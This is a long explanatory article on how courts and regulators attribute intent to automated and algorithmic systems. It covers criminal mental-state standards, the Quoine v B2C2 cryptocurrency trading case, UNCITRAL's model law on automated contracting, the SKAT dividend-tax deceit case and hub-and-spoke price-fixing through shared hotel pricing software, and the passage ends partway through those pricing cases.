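# How courts and regulators attribute intent to automated and algorithmic systems

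## What intent means in law and how it is proved

Many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. The same death can be murder or manslaughter, and the same false statement can be fraud or a mistake, depending on what the person wanted, knew or chose to ignore. Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Contract law, competition law and financial regulation have their own requirements about intention, knowledge and agreement. Legislatures and courts made most of these rules with human decisions in mind. Software now sets prices, places orders and concludes contracts without a person deciding each step, so courts and regulators have had to work out where to find the required state of mind.

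Suppose a firm leaves a trading program running overnight. Months earlier, a programmer wrote a fallback rule that makes the program keep offering to sell at a preset price if it receives no market prices. One night the data feed fails. Under this rule, the program sells digital currency at two hundred times the market rate to a buyer whose own software places the matching order automatically. In the morning the buyer wants its money back, and a regulator wants to know whether the seller deliberately set up the rule to make buyers overpay.

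The state of mind that counts might be that of the programmer, the trader who switched the program on, the firm or (some scholars now argue) the program itself. It is also unclear which moment counts, because the writing of the rule, the decision to use it and the sale are months apart. Somebody also has to prove the state of mind, although no human was thinking about the sale when it happened.

### The ladder of mental states

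American lawyers usually start from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, wrote the code for state legislatures to copy. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters wanted legislatures to replace words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. The table gives the definitions, from most to least culpable, as they apply to a harmful result (here, a buyer paying the absurd price).

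| State of mind | Definition | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wrote the fallback in order to catch buyers whenever the feed fails |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wanted only to keep the program quoting, but knew that the feed fails every Sunday and that some buyer would then overpay |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | Saw the fallback misfire in some of the tests and released it anyway |
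| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not, in a gross deviation from reasonable care | Never thought about feed failures, as any careful programmer would have |

The program behaves identically in all four rows, which differ only in what the programmer wanted or knew before it ran.

Under the Code, proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, and negligence is not enough. A conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the offence is meant to prevent. This rule covers if-then instructions in software, so a programmer who wrote "if the feed fails, overcharge" cannot avoid liability by arguing that the feed might never have failed. The program itself falls outside the Code's definitions, because an "act"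 is a bodily movement and a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. A prosecutor therefore has to find something that a human being did, such as writing the rule or switching the program on.

Unlike the Code, English law treats a result as intended when a person knows it is virtually certain, even if he does not aim at it. This is called oblique intent. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), in which a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the boy seriously. The jury convicted him of murder after the trial judge told them they could find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn held that a result foreseen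 as virtually certain is intended, but that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The programmer who knows about the Sunday failures therefore intends the overcharge under the English test, but only knows of it under the Code, where "intentionally" means "purposely". *Woollin* is a murder case, however, and Lord Steyn added that intent need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law.

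Recklessness is the level of fault that matters most when a dangerous thing acts without its owner's direction, and it depends on what the owner was aware of. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, compares two prosecutions that show how much findings of recklessness depend on the facts. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, there had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold the animals. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. On review, the state's supreme court held that the charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering life, so the case could be decided without asking what the dogs intended. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives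 knew of the flaw and left it in to save money. The jury acquitted.

### Inferring, attributing and replacing a state of mind

Direct proof of a mental state is rare, so courts normally infer it from conduct and circumstances. The classic American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap collector, took three tons of spent bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He took them in broad daylight and told investigators everything, saying he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge said felonious intent was "presumed by his own act" and refused to let the jury consider Morissette's belief.

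The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that intent is a question of fact for the jury, which must decide it from all the circumstances and not from the taking alone. He noted that Morissette knew he was on government land and asked no one's permission, but also that he was open, candid and of good character, and that the casings lay rusting in heaps. England reached a similar position by statute. In 1960 the House of Lords had held that a killer was deemed to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under that section, a court need not infer intent merely because a result was the natural and probable consequence of an act, and must look at all the evidence.

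Private thoughts matter much less in contract law. In the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a restaurant owner wrote on the back of a guest check that he and his wife would sell their farm for $50,000, and both signed. He later said that he had been drinking and that it was a joke. The court ordered the sale. It thought the evidence showed a serious deal, but added that a secret joke would have made no difference, because the buyer reasonably took the words at face value. The opinion's one exception, which matters for absurd prices, is that private intention counts if the other party knows the signer attaches a different, unreasonable meaning to his words. On this approach, the overnight sale looks like a binding contract, and the remaining dispute is over what the buyer knew about the seller's mistake.

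The *Morissette* jury had to infer the defendant's actual state of mind, and he could try to show that the inference was wrong. The judges in *Lucy* instead applied an objective standard. They asked what a reasonable observer would have understood, so evidence of the seller's actual thoughts had almost no value. Negligence also uses an objective standard. Attribution is a third technique, which treats one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for what employees do within the scope of their work even if the employer knew nothing of it, and similar rules attribute individuals' states of mind to a company. A court considering the overnight sale could infer the programmer's purpose from the code, attribute that purpose to the firm, or skip both steps and ask whether a reasonable firm would have released the program.

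### Wilful blindness

Courts treat a person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew it, because they consider him as culpable as someone who did. Under the Model Penal Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

The Supreme Court set a stricter test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. According to Mondaq, the maker of the rival fryer had copied a foreign model that carried no American patent markings and had not told its patent lawyer about the copying. The case was the first in which the Court held that wilful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge, according to the Congressional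 Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). The Court also rejected the lower court's looser test, which required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* quotes the objection that this test requires no "active efforts" to stay ignorant.

That limit could matter a good deal for companies that use opaque software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests that courts may infer a culpable state of mind when a firm deliberately declines to run available tests of how its AI system behaves under stress. This seems right when an engineer has already reported a likely problem and a manager cancels the test that would confirm it. A firm that never got round to testing looks more like the indifferent defendant whom the *Global-Tech* test excludes.

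### How much proof

The amount of proof required depends on what the court is deciding. At the start of a US federal civil case, the claimant only has to plead facts that make the claim plausible. The judge takes those facts as true and decides whether the case may go on, usually to the stage where the claimant can demand documents. After *Global-Tech*, for instance, a patent owner suing over induced infringement has to allege plausibly that the manufacturer actually knew of the patent or was wilfully blind to it. Alleging that the manufacturer should have known is no longer enough. This standard is low, but it can be hard to meet when the program is secret, because the defendant holds the code, logs and internal messages that would show intent.

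At trial, most civil claims are decided on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact must be more likely than not. American courts require clear and convincing evidence, a middle standard, for some more serious civil questions, including fraud in many states. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of the mental element as well as the act. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025), a standard jury instruction, allows jurors to find intent from circumstantial evidence only if the prosecution has proved each fact essential to that conclusion beyond reasonable doubt. English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure". McKeown, Keane and Stares report survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take this to mean "absolutely certain". The buyer might therefore win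 a civil claim using a test log that showed the fallback had misfired before, while a jury could not convict the programmer on the same evidence if it remained possible that she never opened the log.

### Does the program's own intent matter?

Scholars disagree about what to do when software behaved as if it had the relevant state of mind but no human had it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, anyone can avoid it by handing the job to a program. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and hold the people who design and use the programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. They would treat a language model that invents a criminal record for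 somebody like a defectively designed product, rather than ask whether it acted with malice.

Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that subjective standards protect people's liberty, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some subjective understanding that the statements were threatening, because otherwise people would censor lawful speech out of fear. The argument is persuasive for programs, but Ayres and Balkin also insist that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", and human beings do have liberty to lose. Their presumption about foreseeable consequences closely resembles the one that Parliament removed in 1967 and that the Supreme Court refused to allow against Morissette. It does little harm in suits for damages,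 which are mostly what their worked examples, defamation and copyright, involve. In a criminal court, it could mean convicting someone of a crime that requires purpose on proof only of carelessness.

Gervais and Nay think the premise that AI systems lack intentions is irrelevant. In their view, the law uses intent to decide when a promise binds, to separate the blameworthy from the unlucky, and to mark conduct that calls for heightened duties, not to describe inner life. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore argue that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the person or firm behind the system, without deciding whether the system is conscious or giving it legal status.

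This fits contract law very well but criminal law less comfortably. The fact that jurors infer intent from circumstances does not settle whether intent is a real state of mind. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette* for the functional view (one footnote quotes the words "must be inferred" from a page of the opinion where they do not appear), but Justice Jackson objected that the trial judge had substituted a legal construct for a real inquiry into what Morissette believed. English judges talk the same way. In *R v Leslie*, a murder case discussed in Smith's *Adverse inference* (2026), the court called the defendant's state of mind "a fact just as much as any action or inaction".

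Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, makes the broadest claim. In a 2010 article and later in his book *When Robots Kill*, he argued that an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime, alongside its programmer or user. He reasons that a crime consists of a forbidden act and a mental element, and that for most offences the mental element is cognitive. In his view, a system that takes in and processes facts has knowledge in the legal sense, and one that pursues a goal has intent. Hatred and remorse, he adds, are irrelevant to nearly every offence. He also argues that if a company can be a defendant without having a body, there is no principled reason to exclude a machine.

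Gervais and Nay reject this step, even though their theory seems to lead to it. They argue that punishment presupposes someone we can meaningfully blame, and that it poses little threat to an AI agent that can reappear in another copy. The corporate analogy has a separate weakness. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern company, have always operated through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

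The question of machine intent remains even if we set aside machine guilt. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents that obey human laws, and they worry about agents doing things that would be illegal if a human did them. For a crime like theft, the outward act alone is not enough to make that comparison, because three tons of bomb casings on a truck look the same whether or not the driver believes they were abandoned.

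## Contracts made by computer programs: whose knowledge counts

An outward act is enough to form most contracts, so legislatures could let computers make them without settling what a computer knows. In the United States the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that almost every state has enacted. It calls a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it an "electronic agent". Ohio's version of section 14, as printed by the legal research service Trellis, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. E-SIGN, the federal statute of 2000, forbids courts to refuse enforcement solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as its action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Despite its name, an electronic agent is a tool whose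 user becomes a party to the contract, not a legal agent with authority from a principal.

Neither provision deals with what the parties knew. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to the ordinary law, under which knowledge sometimes matters, as the exception in *Lucy v. Zehmer* shows. When two programs make a contract overnight, no person knows about it at the time.

### A sale at 250 times the market price

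The leading decision on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), whose facts closely resemble the overnight sale imagined earlier. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. It accounted for about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. Its pricing program took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English firm, traded on Quoine's exchange through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost single-handedly.

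Boonen's software calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. With too few orders, it could not calculate prices and would stop. To prevent that, Boonen programmed it to always add an artificial price, the "deep price", to its internal list. For sales of ether (ETH), the deep price was 10 bitcoin (BTC) per ETH, while the market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 BTC.

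On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several of its systems but forgot to make the matching changes to its pricing program. The program could no longer receive outside prices and stopped placing new ETH orders. No warning appeared because notifications for such errors were off. Over the next six days users filled the old orders, leaving fewer orders in the order book.

On the night of 19 April the exchange's software revalued the accounts of two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, who were trading with ETH borrowed from Quoine. Because so few orders remained, it calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and it automatically bought ETH for them at the best available price to repay the debt. After it had used up the cheaper sell orders, the lowest remaining were B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 BTC per ETH. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ETH, worth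 some 12 BTC at the market rate, for about 3,092 BTC. Pulsar's share of that amount was 3,000 BTC, although it owned only about 13.5 BTC.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, since Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine had written a clause that let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the clause was not part of the contract because Quoine had put it in a risk statement on its website without giving users proper notice.

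Quoine therefore fell back on the law of unilateral mistake, which has two versions in Singapore. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. A mistake about the background to the deal is not enough at common law. The standard example is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. A seller may keep quiet about that misunderstanding unless he knows the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats. Quoine argued that Pulsar and Tomita had believed they were buying at near the market price, and that Boonen had set the deep price to profit from such errors.

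### The majority: what the programmer knew

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academic critics whose article the court discussed, saw a dilemma in this. If knowledge has to exist when the contract forms, anyone who trades by computer escapes the law of mistake altogether. But if the programmer's earlier knowledge is what counts, the programmer would have to predict a mistake that someone else makes months later.

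The trial judge had looked for the person who caused the machine to behave as it did. He reasoned that for a kitchen blender this is the person who puts in the ingredients and turns it on, while for trading software it is the programmer. He concluded that a court should examine what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the relevant part of the software. Four of the five appeal judges agreed because the software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop its own responses. Boonen had programmed everything it did that night, so they traced the trades back to him.

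The majority widened the period, however. They said a court should also consider what the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learned at any time up to the contract, because someone may discover a fault and leave the program running to profit from it. They answered the Nostradamus objection by asking about a type of mistake instead of a particular one. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept the offer except by mistake, and whether he set out to exploit that.

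The judge then decided the question on the evidence about why Boonen had chosen 10 BTC. Boonen testified that the software needed some price to work from, or it would fail whenever the order book emptied. The price also had to protect B2C2 if a sale went through in freak conditions. He had started with a very high figure, then cut it to 50 and later to 10, and the judge accepted that his reasons were legitimate. Boonen knew that the order book might empty, but he thought a sale at the deep price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. No evidence suggested that he had thought about customers trading on borrowed money, whose forced purchases made the sales possible. He changed his code on 13 April, the same day as Quoine's password mistake, but the judge accepted that he knew nothing about the mistake. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister. Prosecutors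 look for similar evidence of a programmer's reasons in market-manipulation cases.

At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine argued that the email proved he knew there had been a mistake. The majority said it proved only what he thought after the trades, which was too late to matter, and that a man who had laid a trap would not have reacted this way.

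The judges also reasoned that nobody was mistaken about a term of the contract, because both programs had worked as designed. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, a mistake like the trainer's about his oats. The absence of a mistake about a term was enough to defeat the common-law plea. Boonen's knowledge mattered chiefly to the claim in equity, where the court left open whether a mistake about the circumstances might be enough.

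The majority's test is hard to satisfy. Very few offers would be accepted only by a mistaken person, and a programmer who honestly imagines one buyer accepting without a mistake, even in strange market conditions, is probably safe. The test also benefits people who do not think ahead. Boonen's case was helped by the fact that he had never worked out how a sale at 10 BTC might happen, although in equity a court can still ask what a reasonable programmer would have realised.

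### Mance's dissent: what a human trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court sitting in Singapore, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed there had been no mistake about a term, so he did not base his decision on the common law. But he thought a sufficiently fundamental mistake about the circumstances could justify undoing the trades in equity.

His main objection was that the majority concentrated on what Boonen had in mind beforehand. In an ordinary case, a judge asks what the parties knew about the market when they dealt. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market sees the mistake at once. The majority's approach left out the best evidence of error, which was that nothing had happened in any market to explain a price 250 times too high. It also required Quoine to prove either that Boonen foresaw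 the events of that night, which was impossible, or that no sale at the deep price could ever happen except by mistake.

Mance would ask instead whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything other than a fundamental error. The answer would be the same whether the trader learned of the trades in advance, at the time or the next morning. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them do not agree to be bound by the results of an obvious breakdown. The answer was easy here because Boonen had given it himself in the 6.15 email, which the trial judgment did not mention. Boonen had testified that he thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Mance doubted that this thought lasted more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to fifteen exchanges.

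The majority considered a hypothetical trader "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to deal without a last look at the terms. Mance thought it more artificial to judge a contract by what somebody believed long before it existed. He also pointed out that contract law is generally objective. English courts treat dishonesty in a similar way. They first establish what the defendant knew, then apply an objective standard of honesty.

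He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because a mouse eating through the cable or a hacker cutting the connection could have caused the same problem, and courts would still have to decide those cases. He also thought it didn't matter that Quoine could have covered the risk in its terms, since the same is true of many mistakes that courts correct.

Mance considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as resulting from an error. He would have made the contracts voidable rather than void, so that a court could refuse to unwind them if an innocent third party had bought the bitcoin in the meantime. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody argued that this should prevent relief.

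The dissent seems fairer between these parties, but it leaves uncertainty about where a very good price becomes an obvious error. A price 250 times the market rate is easy to classify, while a 20% discount in a falling market is not. An exchange can reduce that uncertainty by writing price limits into its rules, if it tells its users about them.

### When nobody wrote the rule

Suppose B2C2 had used a learning system that its developers trained on past trades to maximise profit, and the system had learned to ask for 10 BTC whenever the order book was thin, because such offers occasionally paid off in training. Nobody would have chosen the figure or known about it. A court tracing the trade back to a person would find someone who had chosen only a goal and some data. If the court asked whether that person knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, the answer would nearly always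 be no, and the immunity that Low and Mik feared would return.

Parts of the majority's approach would still work. An operator who sees the system making absurd sales and leaves it running has the necessary knowledge before the next contract. In equity, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested the system on an empty order book. Neither approach helps much with the first bad trade by a system that its developers had tested sensibly. A judge could still ask Mance's question unchanged, because it is about the trade rather than the code.

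Whose mental state counts when a non-deterministic system makes a contract and no human is involved at the time? The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls this the "Knowledge Issue". The trial judge in *Quoine* had anticipated the problem and expected the law to develop for AI with "a mind of its own".

Whether a program is deterministic may be the wrong test. In a guide for legislators, UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, describes a non-deterministic system as one whose output in a particular case can be predicted only within a range of probabilities. A trained neural network with its random element switched off counts as deterministic, yet its developers may be unable to foresee what it will offer. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had written the rule that set the price. Courts would do better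 to ask whether anybody wrote such a rule than whether the program involves chance.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which UNCITRAL adopted in 2024 and countries can choose to enact, covers both kinds of system. It provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them, even if the outcome was unexpected. A person who breaks a legal rule also cannot escape the consequences just because an automated system carried out the action.

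The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was that a court could infer state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They left this to judges because the legal requirements and the situations vary so much.

They did include an optional article on unexpected outputs. One party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other did not expect it. The article applies even when the system worked as designed. It would protect a dealer whose AI system offered a new car for one dollar, because any buyer would realise the dealer did not expect such an offer.

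In *Quoine*, the relevant action would be the purchase that the exchange's software made for Pulsar and Tomita. They could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and a reasonable trader in B2C2's position would have known that. This comes close to Mance's result. However, the article applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would surely have argued that the term making filled orders irreversible was such an agreement.

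In Europe the question is still open. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission was weighing whether to integrate the UN model law or to rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The May 2026 draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains such terms, but the European Law Institute had not adopted it. Standard terms suit the members of an exchange, who all sign up to the same rules, but will be less useful to strangers whose programs deal with each other once.

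### Deceiving a machine

A similar problem arises when the program receives a false statement. To win a claim for deceit in English law, a claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement, knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true, and that the statement induced the claimant to act. If only a program processed the statement, it is not obvious that anyone was induced to act.

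In *Renault v Fleetpro*, a 2007 English case about false claims to a discount on cars, Judge Richard Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an assistant typed the orders into Renault UK's computer, which ordered the cars from the French parent company and recorded them as part of the discount scheme. The judge described the assistant as "the last human brain in contact with the claim".

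The High Court of Justice took this further in a much larger case, *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). Between 2012 and 2015, the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid out about 12.1 billion kroner (£1.4 billion) on 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax. The claims came from "cum-ex" trading, in which people agree to buy shares by the day a company declares a dividend but receive them only after the date that determines who gets the dividend. None of the claims was valid under Danish tax law. SKAT sued the people behind them in London for deceit and lost.

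Mr Justice Andrew Baker accepted that a claimant can rely on a statement that nobody thinks about. His example was an online form on which applicants make a statement by ticking a box, with software that rejects any form without the tick. The system's designers required the tick because they took it to mean that the applicant was making that statement. They relied on the statement in advance, and the system completes their reliance each time it processes a form.

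The judge called this "systemic reliance" and saw no reason to confine it to computers. The result is the same if a clerk checks for ticks without reading the form. It can be the same even if the clerk misunderstands the form, because his understanding does not affect whether he approves it.

This mattered because a person took the decisive step at SKAT, although *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Dechert, describes the system as largely automated. An official, Sven Nielsen, went through up to about 80 applications a day and entered the details into a computer, which generated the payments. He had learned the job informally in the mid-1980s, and nobody had taught him what owning a share meant in law. SKAT pleaded that Nielsen had understood the documents to contain the false statements, but the judge found that his work was "mechanistic and unthinking".

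SKAT therefore needed to rely on what the designers of the process had in mind. Courts normally presume that a fraudulent statement had its intended effect, but the evidence in this case displaced that presumption. According to Dechert, SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed the process to depend on the statements. In the judge's view, SKAT had hardly any working controls and would have paid anyway. He also held that the documents did not, for the most part, make the statements SKAT complained of, and that the main organisers, though dishonest in other ways, had not thought they were telling SKAT anything untrue.

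According to the High Court of Justice's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP Press Summary* (2025), a victim's failure to spot a fraud is no defence. But SKAT had difficulty because its process checked almost nothing and so hardly depended on what applicants said. The Court of Appeal is due to hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

Like the majority in Singapore, the English judge looked for the missing state of mind in the people who had set up the process, but his approach is hard to apply to systems that learn. An insurer might train a model on past claims to decide which new ones to pay, without anyone making a particular statement a condition of payment. After a fraud, the insurer could prove that the false statement made a difference by running the model again without it and showing that the model would have refused the claim. On the judge's reasoning, the insurer would also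 need to show that its designers expected claimants to make such statements and built the system on that basis. He would allow a court to presume this where submitting the required documents inevitably involves making an important statement, so an insurer that asks direct questions on its form is in a much stronger position than one that lets a model read whatever claimants choose to send.

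## Shared pricing software: how courts infer an agreement

A price-fixing claim requires a state of mind that competitors share, whereas contract and deceit cases usually depend on what one party knew. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges read those words as requiring an agreement. The Third Circuit described such an agreement in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about Atlantic City hotels, as a "unity of purpose" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". When rival hotels take their prices from the same program, each may have signed up separately without speaking to the others. A court then has to decide whether their shared use of the program amounts to such a commitment.

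Price-fixing among competitors is illegal *per se*, so a court in a civil case does not ask what effect it had or what the firms hoped to achieve. Judges assess most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. That inquiry is long and expensive, and defendants usually win, so claimants try hard to show an agreement among the competitors themselves.

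### Why parallel prices are not enough

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price, and the other sees the new sign and does the same. Each owner expects the other to match any price cut, so both keep their prices high. Drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had agreed on prices, but section 1 does not apply because there was no agreement.

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a court could not write a sensible order against the two owners, because it would have to tell each to set prices without considering what the other was likely to do, and no rational seller can do that.

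Claimants without direct proof of an agreement need "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement a better explanation of the parallel prices than independent choice. The Third Circuit recognises three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. Conduct counts as being against a firm's interests if it would be irrational in a competitive market. Signs of a traditional conspiracy include exchanges of assurances or the adoption of a common plan, even without evidence of a meeting.

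In a market with only a few sellers, having a motive to collude and acting against self-interest are weaker evidence of an agreement. The petrol station owners both have a motive to keep prices high, and each gives up sales by not undercutting the other, but they have not agreed to anything. In such markets, courts look harder for evidence that the firms communicated or relied on one another.

How strong the plus factors must be depends on the stage of the case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They described parallel behaviour and asserted that an agreement explained it. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had obvious reasons of its own to stay in its territory. A complaint must contain enough facts to create a reasonable expectation that the exchange of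 documents will reveal evidence of an agreement, but it need not show that an agreement is probable.

The test is harder to meet at summary judgment, when the judge has the documents and testimony and decides whether a jury needs to hear the case. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers claimed that Japanese manufacturers had conspired for about twenty years to drive them out of business by selling at a loss in the United States. The Supreme Court doubted that anyone would accept two decades of losses for uncertain later profits. It held that claimants relying on circumstantial evidence must offer something that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. Evidence that fits competition as well as conspiracy is not enough. A chart of hotel prices rising together might therefore help a complaint survive dismissal but be too weak to get the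 case to a jury.

### Accepting a plan without meeting the others

Firms can form an agreement without direct contact. The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In 1934 the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees. He told them that to keep showing their best films in his cinemas, they had to stop cheaper cinemas from later showing those films for less than 25 cents or in a double bill. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct proof that they had discussed the letter with one another.

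The Court nevertheless upheld the finding that they had conspired. Each distributor could see that the others had received the same demand. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the rest, while all stood to gain if everyone complied. The plan also broke sharply with past practice, and the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who could have denied an agreement. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

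Lawyers now call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The cinema manager was the hub, the distributors were the spokes, and the agreement among the distributors was the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate deals between the hub and each spoke.

US competition agencies have applied this reasoning to software, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The agencies argued that a vendor's proposal of collective action can be the invitation, and that a firm can accept it by signing up for the program. They also argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differ.

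The comparison works only if the vendor's offer resembles the cinema manager's letter. His plan made no commercial sense for any recipient unless the others joined, and they all knew that. A hotel, by contrast, may buy pricing software simply because it forecasts demand better than a manager with a spreadsheet, and the hotel then benefits whether or not its rivals buy the same product. To find an agreement among the buyers (the rim), a court needs evidence that they understood the product to depend on their rivals' participation.

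### Two lawsuits over one vendor's software

Cendyn, a technology company, licenses GuestRev to hotels. The program recommends room prices at least once a day, and a hotel can put it on "autopilot" so that the recommendations go straight into the hotel's own system. Guests sued Cendyn and casino-hotels in Las Vegas, and other guests sued Cendyn and casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Both cases reached appeals courts at the pleading stage. The table lists the guests' allegations.

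| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public data | Hotels gave Cendyn their data, but the guests did not allege that it used one hotel's data in another's recommendations | The program processed each hotel's current prices and occupancy together with its rivals' |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
| Overrides | Staff needed special permission | Staff needed special permission, for use only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode |
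| Rates and occupancy | Hotels charged more even though this reduced occupancy | From 2017 to 2019 occupancy fell 8% while room revenue rose about 22% |
| Adoption | One hotel at a time, from 2004 to about 2014 | One hotel at a time, from 2004 to 2018 |
| Claim on appeal | The licences themselves restrained trade | The hotels agreed among themselves through Cendyn |

The Las Vegas guests had also made a hub-and-spoke claim originally. The trial judge found too few facts to infer an agreement among the hotels, and the guests dropped their appeal on that point. They argued instead that each hotel's licence with Cendyn was an agreement, and that the licences together had raised prices.

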